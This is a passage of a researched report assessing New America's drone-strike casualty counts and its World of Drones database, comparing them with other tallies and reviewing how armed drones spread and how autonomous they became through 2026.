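New America also made its own mistakes. In July 2012 Bergen published a chart on CNN's website showing no civilian deaths in Pakistan that year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CNN expert's civilian drone death numbers don't add up* (2012) cited reports of between 3 and 27 civilian deaths. Bergen replied that the Bureau's high estimate came partly from an unreliable Pakistani outlet and partly from a Taliban commander whose claim contradicted every other report.

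That was a fair answer about one strike in February, for which even the Bureau's minimum was zero, but not about a strike on 24 May that hit a mosque. The Bureau cited Agence France-Presse and The News for the deaths of three to eight worshippers, and both were on New America's list. Under its two-report rule, New America should have recorded civilians, but it had entered ten militants in a "compound". By the following April, its figure for 2012 had risen from zero to five.

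The Bureau's staff had written to Bergen in February 2011 about a missing strike and several wrong dates. He thanked them, but the errors were still there almost 18 months later. New America also excluded from its totals at least 81 deaths at a religious school in October 2006, because Pakistan's army had claimed responsibility for the attack. New America seems to have added them by 2013, judging by the two large strikes that Bergen mentioned for 2006.

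One of the Bureau's criticisms was unfair. It objected that New America's total was about 400 below the CIA's, but it used only New America's low estimate of 1,870. The CIA's updated figure was around 2,300, well below New America's high estimate of 2,873.

Entries that are never updated are a bigger problem than wrong dates. In February 2012 the Associated Press published an investigation based on interviews with 80 witnesses in Waziristan. According to Chris Woods, who ran the Bureau's project, it found previously unknown evidence of civilian deaths in a fifth of the strikes it sampled. A count based on first-day coverage would miss these deaths. Bergen cited the investigation in his defence, but New America had not yet added the findings to its database.

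### Columbia's recount of 2011

Grut and Naureen Shah tested the three counts directly. (Shah wrote the book's chapter on the CIA and the military.) For every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011, they reread the articles the three organisations had listed, without looking for new ones. They recorded the lowest and highest numbers in the press for each strike, unless a later report had clearly replaced them. When reports conflicted on whether five dead men were militants or civilians, Grut and Shah entered 0–5 for each group.

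At Columbia, Grut and Shah found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths. New America counted 3 to 9, the Long War Journal 30, and the Bureau 68 to 157. Adding the people New America classed as unknown raises its minimum to about 30, still less than half of Grut and Shah's.

The recount also graded how well the press had identified the dead. It rated an identification as strong if reports named the person or an independent investigation had confirmed the person's status. The evidence was strong for 56 civilians, 78 percent of the minimum count, but for only 105 militants, or 32 percent. For 36 to 71 of the supposed militants, the only evidence was an anonymous official's word. New America's method therefore tended to accept the "militant" label more easily than the "civilian" label, even though the evidence for it was weaker.

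Grut and Shah's figures show how many published reports of civilian deaths New America had missed. They do not present these figures as the true death toll, since they relied on the same flawed articles.

In the exchange that Grut and Shah describe, New America never publicly answered Columbia's findings. Bergen declined to talk to them in July 2012, writing that the website should have the answers to any questions. Two weeks later, Rowland asked for the findings in writing and said they were under review. In late August, New America changed how it recorded its data and altered its entries for individual strikes in line with the discrepancies Columbia had found. It also added a strike it had missed, on 26 October 2011, which reportedly killed 13 to 22 people.

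New America later raised its estimate of civilian deaths in 2011 from single digits to around 60. Bergen's table of April 2013 gives 56 to 64, and Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data*, a breakdown by year and country, gives 49 to 63 as of June 2016. New America had in effect conceded the point, though its upper figure remained below Columbia's lowest. By its later count, anyone who quoted the old number in the first half of 2012 had understated civilian deaths roughly tenfold.

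### What only the government could investigate

Sarah Holewinski (2014) thinks outsiders could not settle how many civilians drones had killed. *Just Trust Us*, her chapter of the book, begins with Obama's assurance in January 2012 that drones had "not caused a huge number of civilian casualties". She sees reason to doubt it, but the programme's secrecy left the public with little except the president's word. Drones film their targets around the clock, so the government has evidence about who was there that no newspaper can get.

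She also wanted officials to look beyond the number of deaths. In Christian Science Monitor's *Lack of oversight*, she complained that members of Congress heard mainly about the next target. She wanted them to find out what the drones were doing to people on the ground and whether the anger a killing caused outweighed its benefit, which a death count can't show. Grut and Shah went further, calling the outside estimates "an inadequate and dangerous substitute" for official ones, because they could persuade the public that it already knew the human toll.

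Bergen told the Senate that members of the intelligence committees had met monthly at CIA headquarters since early 2010 to review recordings of strikes. But video can fail to show who is inside a building. In 2015 a strike killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid worker held hostage by al-Qaeda. Obama said afterwards that the government had watched the targeted building for "hundreds of hours", yet it hadn't known that any civilians were inside.

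The government published its first overall count on 1 July 2016. *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reports that 473 strikes between Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 64 to 116 non-combatants and 2,372 to 2,581 combatants. For the same years, New America's rows in the Just Security breakdown add up to 486 strikes and 216 to 254 civilian deaths, 129 to 161 of them in Pakistan and the rest in Yemen.

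The two counts cover slightly different things. The official one leaves out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and does not name the countries it includes. In *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016), Long War Journal thought that Libya was probably among them and that the figures covered ground raids as well as air strikes. New America's rows do not include Libya. The government also counted a person as a non-combatant if it lacked enough evidence that he was a combatant, whereas New America's count of 216 to 254 excludes people it classed as unknown. These differences should all make the official figure higher, but it is less than half of New America's.

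Because the strike counts are so close, the dispute must be mostly about who died in them. ODNI gave three reasons for its lower figure: it had intelligence that outsiders lacked, it could identify members of armed groups who looked like civilians to the press, and terrorist groups planted false stories. It denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant. Any of these reasons may be valid for a given strike, but nobody could check, because the government published a single total covering seven years and several countries.

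A cruise missile killed 41 civilians at al-Majala in Yemen in December 2009, and a CIA strike on a tribal meeting in Pakistan killed at least 35 people in 2011. An article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, inferred that the government had left both strikes out of its count, because together they exceeded all the deaths it had admitted. Their combined toll of at least 76 exceeds only the government's low figure. The official maximum could include both strikes, but this would leave at most 40 deaths for the other 471.

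### How the numbers spread

The Bureau, though critical, acknowledged in 2012 that the American media used New America's data more often than any other source of drone statistics. Grut and Shah call the result an echo chamber, because researchers compiled estimates from news stories and journalists then quoted those estimates in new stories, often without the warnings that came with them.

After the 2013 hearing, a senator asked Bergen whether drones had killed 4,700 people. His reply, *Questions for the Record for Peter Bergen* (Bergen, 2013), gave a combined range of 2,439 to 3,982 deaths for Pakistan and Yemen, including 476 to 698 civilians or unknown. He thought 4,700 was possible if the count included every American drone deployment. New America did not yet track Somalia, and it left out Afghanistan because the strikes there were part of an open war.

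Zenko simplified the data further in June 2014 by averaging the three organisations' ranges, which gave 2,878 dead in Pakistan, including 376 civilians. These figures blend three definitions of a civilian and look far more certain than the ranges behind them. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of whether Obama's rule of "near certainty" reduced civilian deaths, notes that scholars had used the same data to support opposite conclusions. The New York Times was still using the Pakistan figures in June 2025, but as a historical record.

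### Somalia, and the end of separate drone figures

By 2016 New America had added Somalia and still marked which strikes had not come from drones. In the Just Security breakdown, which covers all three countries from 2009 to June 2016, only 25 of the 514 strikes were not drone strikes, but in Somalia 9 of 26 were not. After 2017 New America stopped separating drone strikes from other air strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Its Somalia charts as of 7 May 2026, reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2026), also include ground raids.

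As a result, the newer data can't show whether drones kill fewer civilians than piloted aircraft do, which is one of the main claims made for them. It also can't show how much of a growing air campaign depends on drones. But the old distinction between drone and jet strikes was never very firm. Bergen had told the Senate that it was often unclear which had struck in Yemen, and that villagers gave conflicting accounts. Yemen's president had also promised an American general that Yemen would keep claiming the American bombs as its own.

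The combined figures show a steep rise. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reported that New America had counted 13 operations in Somalia in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 by October 2019. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counted 126 for 2025. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) gave the American military's own figures of 124 air strikes in 2025 and at least 68 more partway through 2026. The Long War Journal (2026) counted 132 for 2025. The three counts for 2025 are close, which suggests that the number of strikes is no longer seriously in doubt.

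Airwars, a monitoring group that took over the Bureau's work in 2019, found local allegations of up to 280 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, many more than earlier counts. A critique published by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objects that Airwars attributed some strikes to the United States only because reports mentioned "international partners". Other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, also bomb Somalia.

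New America now depends heavily on the military whose strikes it counts. Africa Command's press releases in early 2025 often left out the number of strikes, so New America had to ask, and learned that there had been ten by 5 March (New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025)). A month later the command supplied the missing death tolls. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) put the total at about 76 people killed in 14 strikes, and the command called them all combatants.

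The command has since released less information. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* reported that the command had paused casualty estimates, citing a "temporary" policy review, and the Long War Journal notes that it sometimes also withholds the location of a strike. In mid-2025 New America counted 109 to 174 people killed in 34 strikes, according to Task & Purpose (2025). By the end of the year the number of operations had almost quadrupled, but the count of militants killed was still just under 200. Probably nobody outside the military knew how many people the later strikes had killed, though they may have killed very few.

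## What did the book and World of Drones say about the spread and automation of drones, and were they right?

The American military owned fewer than 50 drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, and none had fired a weapon in combat. By late 2012 it had about 7,500. In *World of Drones*, the book's second chapter of data, Bergen and Rowland (2014) counted 82 countries that owned drones of some type in December 2013. They could confirm that only three of these, the United States, Britain and Israel, had used armed ones. Some countries flew drones without buying any. Australia, for example, borrowed Israeli drones to use in Afghanistan.

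### How the database works

The online version of World of Drones puts countries into three groups: those that have used armed drones in combat, those that have armed drones but have not used them in combat, and those that are developing them. New America's researchers compiled it from hundreds of news reports and government documents. They also graded each country's aircraft by the US Air Force's tier system, which UNDEF's *Un mundo de drones*, an Argentine defence university's repost of one edition, explains:

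- **Tier I:** drones that fly low and for short periods, such as the Orbiter.
- **Tier II:** MALE drones, such as the Predator and Reaper.
- **Tier II+:** drones that fly high and for long periods, such as the Global Hawk.

The tiers were a reasonable way to sort military aircraft in 2013, but they left out mini and micro drones, the kind that later mattered most in Ukraine.

In November 2015 the database listed about 80 countries with military drones and at least 680 development programmes run by governments, companies and research institutes, according to New America's *Drones* (2015). Singer wrote that article with Konstantin Kakaes, a New America fellow who wrote the book's chapter on the history of drones. The number of countries with military drones had hardly changed in two years, and the number that had used armed drones in combat had risen only from three to four, with the addition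 of Pakistan.

More countries had armed drones than had used them. According to *All of These Countries Now Have Armed Drones* (Dillow, 2016), New America's 2015 list included ten countries: the United States, Britain, China, Israel, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia and South Africa. It also included two armed groups, Hamas and Hezbollah.

The edition of World of Drones that UNDEF reposted lists nine countries that had used armed drones in combat, adding Iraq, Nigeria, Iran, Turkey and Azerbaijan to the earlier four. It mentions the Pentagon's February 2017 announcement that it would retire the Predator, so it dates from then or later. New America revised its page on armed groups in 2018 and its list of countries in 2019. That list predates the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia and Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so World of Drones is best read as a record of the 2010s.

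### Why the lists of countries disagree

The number of "drone powers" ranges from about a dozen to well over a hundred, depending on the definition. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020), from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York State, reported that 95 countries had military drones, but could confirm only 12 that operated armed ones. Another 22 were buying or developing armed drones, or had operated them but probably no longer did.

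Drone Wars UK, a campaign group unconnected with the book, counts only states with armed MALE drones. Its *Death on Delivery* counted 48 in March 2025, and its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, lists 54. The group includes aircraft that may not be working. Jordan is on the list although it put its six Chinese drones up for sale and has reportedly withdrawn them from service. Libya is on the list because of drones at a base held by the Libyan National Army, one side in the country's conflict. The group thinks contractors probably fly them.

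Broader definitions give much higher numbers. Patton Rogers (2024), in *De Gruyter Handbook of Drone Warfare*, counts 113 countries and 65 non-state groups with "access to weaponized drone technologies". Within two sentences, the Australian Army Research Centre gives "more than 40" countries with armed drones in 2024 and 118 "today". Nearly 80 countries can't have acquired armed drones in so short a time, so the second figure must rest on a looser definition, perhaps one that includes small drones or one-way attack drones, which carry a built-in warhead and explode when they hit the target.

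| Source | Date | What it counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen and Rowland | December 2013 | Own any drone | 82 |
| Bergen and Rowland | December 2013 | Have used armed drones | 3 |
| World of Drones | 2017 or later | Have used armed drones in combat | 9 |
| Center for the Study of the Drone | March 2020 | Have military drones | 95 |
| Center for the Study of the Drone | March 2020 | Confirmed to operate armed drones | 12 |
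| Patton Rogers | 2024 | Have access to weaponised drone technology | 113 |
| Drone Wars UK | November 2026 | Have armed MALE drones | 54 |

Comparing the 2013 figure of 3 with the 2024 figure of 113 greatly exaggerates the spread of drones, because the first is for use in combat and the second is for access. New America's rule for counting use was not entirely clear. Before Azerbaijan ordered its first Turkish TB2s in June 2020, New America already listed it among the countries that had used armed drones, so it had presumably counted a one-way attack drone, which Drone Wars UK would leave out.

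Drone Wars UK's figures are the best for following the trend because the group has kept to one definition. It counted 20 states at the start of 2021, 43 at the end of 2023 and 54 in November 2026.

### Was the 2013 prediction right?

In 2013 Bergen endorsed a prediction that many states and some armed groups would have armed drones within five years. Almost exactly five years later, Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018) found that nine more states had used armed drones since 2013, bringing the total to twelve, and that another nine were very close to having them. It also counted five armed groups that had used them.

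The prediction about armed groups was clearly correct. The prediction about states is harder to judge, because "many" is vague and twelve countries is about one in sixteen. It was right that the number would grow, but the fastest growth came between 2021 and 2023, after the deadline.

The predictions about where the drones would come from were less accurate. The United States had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement meant mainly for cruise missiles. Its members are supposed to refuse most exports of aircraft, including large drones, that can carry 1,100 pounds for 185 miles or more. China was not a member, and analysts told Dillow that its CH-4 drone cost about a quarter as much as the Reaper it imitated. Of the eleven countries that first acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018, nine got them from China.

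World of Drones recorded this Chinese trade well. But its section on top sellers covers the United States, Israel and China, and Turkey appears only as a country that had used armed drones. In the five years to November 2026, Turkey supplied 21 of the 28 new operators, according to Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*. The references for Bergen and Rowland's chapter include an early sign of this, a Turkish newspaper report from July 2012 that the country would build an armed version of its own drone.

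Growth has slowed since 2023. Drone Wars UK suggests that Baykar, which makes the TB2, may be unable to fill orders as quickly as before, or that most states that want such drones and can afford them already have them. Some governments may also be waiting to see whether one-way attack drones are a better purchase.

### What the new owners did with them

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Dillow in 2016 that the spread of armed drones had become "a little less worrisome". The new owners were using them in wars where piloted aircraft were already dropping bombs, so having drones had not led them into new conflicts. She also said that the United States and a few allies had the satellites and foreign bases to strike almost anywhere, while other countries had Chinese drones that could fly only a few hundred miles from their controllers.

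The second group has since done much harm at short range. Drone Wars UK found that drone strikes in six African countries killed at least 943 civilians in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024. In December 2023, two misdirected Nigerian strikes killed at least 85 people at a religious festival. By November 2026, human rights groups or local media had reported serious civilian harm from MALE drones in 11 of the 17 African states operating them.

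Drone Wars UK concludes that the spread of drones is lowering the threshold for using force. Its examples only partly support this. Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso were already fighting insurgents, which is the pattern Kreps described, and some of them might have bombed the same places from piloted aircraft. Cross-border strikes are better evidence. A Djiboutian drone strike reportedly injured three civilians inside Ethiopia in January 2026, and Niger accused Chad of a strike that killed two people in October, though Chad denied it. It's hard to know whether either government would have sent a piloted aircraft instead.

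In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed the forecasts from his 2014 dissertation after ten years. He thinks he was largely right that "strategic" drones would spread little, while armies everywhere would adopt tactical ones to strengthen forces they already had. His judgment of his own forecast deserves some suspicion, but the forecast fits Kreps's division. Most of the 54 states on Drone Wars UK's list have nothing like the American ability to hunt individuals on another continent. But the gap is narrowing. In May 2026 Belgium sent two drones to Sicily, and crews at a base in Belgium flew them over the Mediterranean.

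### What the book expected of automation

Bergen and Rothenberg's introduction describes "a possible future of autonomous killing machines" as a public fear raised by pilotless aircraft. Several chapters in the last part of the book address the subject more directly.

In *“Drones” Now and What to Expect Over the Next Ten Years*, Werner Dahm (2014), a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objects to the word "unmanned". He points out that keeping a drone in the air takes more people than an F-15 fighter does. It needs a pilot, a sensor operator, mechanics, ground crews and, above all, analysts to go through the video. He expected drones to become more transformative over the next ten years and beyond, and thought most of the public debate ignored this.

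His chapter also covers the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps of an attack: find a target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, fire, and assess the result. According to Bracken, Dahm describes this process as still largely manual and bureaucratic. Bracken adds that the push towards autonomy is likely to worsen the problems of law and control. Dahm also notes that the military had shortened its purchasing procedures to get the new technology sooner because it was so effective.

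Dahm's point about staff explains why a state can buy a TB2 more easily than it can find people to fly it, which the lists of countries don't show. Azerbaijan used its TB2s in combat within months of ordering them, and Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors were at the controls.

*From Orville Wright to September 11* (Kakaes 2014) starts with Operation Anvil in August 1944, when the US Navy converted B-24 bombers to fly by remote control into German targets that ordinary bombing had failed to destroy. An early television camera sent pictures to a control plane up to 50 miles away. The drones could not take off by themselves, so a pilot had to get each one into the air and then bail out. Joseph Kennedy Jr., the future president's elder brother, piloted the first mission and died when the aircraft exploded.

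Judging by Bergen and Rothenberg's index, Kakaes traces the history of drones through the reconnaissance drones of the Vietnam War and Israel's drones to the Predator. The idea of remote attack was therefore old, but it became practical only after other inventions. The early Predator was improvised in the 1990s. Its engineers added satellite links and at first flew it without GPS, so its camera could show a target but not exactly where the target was.

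In their 2015 article, Singer and Kakaes wrote that the biggest change might be drones' ability to work with less and less human control. They distinguished autonomy in flying from autonomy in carrying out a mission. In flying, a small helicopter drone already corrected its rotor speeds constantly without any help, and engineers were working on ways for drones to avoid obstacles and each other. In missions, the American X-47 had landed on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in the air by itself, and the British Taranis was meant to identify and attack targets on its own.

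Neither aircraft went into service. Singer and Kakaes were more accurate about the consumer market. They argued that more capable drones attract more users, which gives companies a reason to improve the drones further. They expected this cycle to drive progress where military contracts had recently failed to. Much of what armed groups and the Ukrainian army later used came from that market.

### Ukraine and the cheap drone

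The war in Ukraine seemed at first to confirm the importance of MALE drones. In the first months of 2022, Ukraine's TB2s often attacked advancing Russian columns. Their use declined over the summer, and there have been few or no sightings since that August. Observers verified the loss of at least eight. Some commentators wanted the United States to send Reapers, but American officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russian air defences would shoot them down.

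The American campaign in Pakistan had never faced this problem. Reapers could circle over Waziristan for hours because nobody there could hit them. An article in Small Wars Journal reported that reconnaissance drones that used to last a few hundred flying hours were lasting only one or two sorties in Ukraine. By its estimate, every NATO member except perhaps the United States would run out of drones within three weeks in such a war. Ukraine could continue only by mass-producing cheap drones.

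Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a soldier steers using live video from the drone's camera. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, so radio jamming can't cut them off from the operator. Others are one-way attack drones that fly deep into Russia. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine secretly launched drones from inside Russia.

The book's largest omission was the use of small, expendable drones in large numbers, although Bergen and Rowland had seen some of the evidence. Their references include articles on South Korean "kamikaze" drones and on Chinese plans for swarms to attack American aircraft carriers, and the chapter discusses the Harop, an Israeli one-way attack drone. World of Drones made this hard to track because its tiers left out the smallest drones and its list of countries didn't show how many drones each had. A country with three TB2s used only in parades would look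 much like one with thousands of FPV drones at the front.

Singer and Kakaes wrote in late 2015 that groups such as Islamic State had used drones for surveillance and smuggling, but not for airstrikes. This account was soon out of date. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* describes how Islamic State and al-Qaeda quickly turned shop-bought drones into weapons in the mid-2010s, using them for propaganda as well as to drop bombs. New America's later edition of World of Drones covers both Islamic State's improvised bomb-dropping drones and the military-grade aircraft that Hezbollah had obtained.

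In August 2018 two armed drones exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as he gave a speech in Caracas. Bergen and his New America colleague Salyk-Virk wrote about the attack that week in *Attack of the assassin drones* (2018). Paterson and Khalil (2026) find in *The ungoverned sky* that drone plots by domestic extremists have since increased rapidly. 3D printing, free design files and AI-assisted navigation have made it easier to build or adapt a weapon. A database based on defence ministries' purchases would include little of this activity.

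### How autonomous are drones in 2026?

*Lessons from the Drone Wars* (2026), from the defence website SLDinfo, argues that most systems described as autonomous are really automated or collaborative, with an intermediate degree of autonomy. A drone that holds its course when the radio link fails is automated. One that steers itself into a vehicle a soldier has already picked out does more, but a person has still chosen the target. A fully autonomous weapon would also find and select the target. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that states are moving towards more autonomous drones with AI built in, as Dahm, Singer and Kakaes expected. Neither source shows how often a drone has chosen and killed a person without anyone's approval, which is what one would most need to know to judge the fear in the book's introduction.

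Other parts of the kill chain have changed more visibly. IISS (2026), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes Delta, a Ukrainian software system that soldiers can open in a web browser through the satellite service Starlink. It gives lower ranks a view of the battlefield they did not have before, so they can make more decisions themselves, and faster. This has sped up the manual process that Dahm described, but people still make the decisions.

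In the book's closing chapter, *Drones and the Emergence of Data-Driven Warfare*, Rothenberg (2014) shares Brooks's view that the usual objections to drones apply equally to piloted aircraft. He thinks drones are distinctive because they involve constant data collection, including on people's daily movements and contacts, or "patterns of life". In principle this could help an attacker kill only combatants, as the laws of war have always required. But the people living under the drones see a distant power choosing its targets by "hidden criteria".

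He was right about how important data would become, but he was writing about a single powerful state watching people who could not do the same. In Ukraine both armies have drones overhead, and the information goes to soldiers in the field as well as to a distant headquarters. His worry about hidden criteria applies better to the African strikes, where victims may not know whose drone attacked them.

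Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at Arizona State University (ASU), drew the most radical conclusion. In *How to Manage Drones* (2014), he asks whether the laws of war are still viable when technology and the nature of conflict are both changing so fast. He compares drones to early cannon, which helped armies win battles but also gave large states power over small ones, because only large states could support the organisation that cannon required. He and Carolyn Mattick, a doctoral student, had already argued for new rules of war in an article that ASU's *Rewriting the rules of war* (2012) summarises. The summary lists drones alongside cyberattacks, self-guided bullets and lethal autonomous robots.

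The cannon comparison has turned out almost backwards for cheap drones, which have helped small groups fight states. Allenby's complaint about the law is partly right. SIPRI notes that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones and that existing export controls cover only some of them. But most of the worst strikes since 2021 were already wrong under the duty to spare civilians, which is much older than drones. In January 2026, for example, Niger's military hit a crowded market and killed at least 17 civilians with a remotely piloted aircraft of a kind the book describes in detail.
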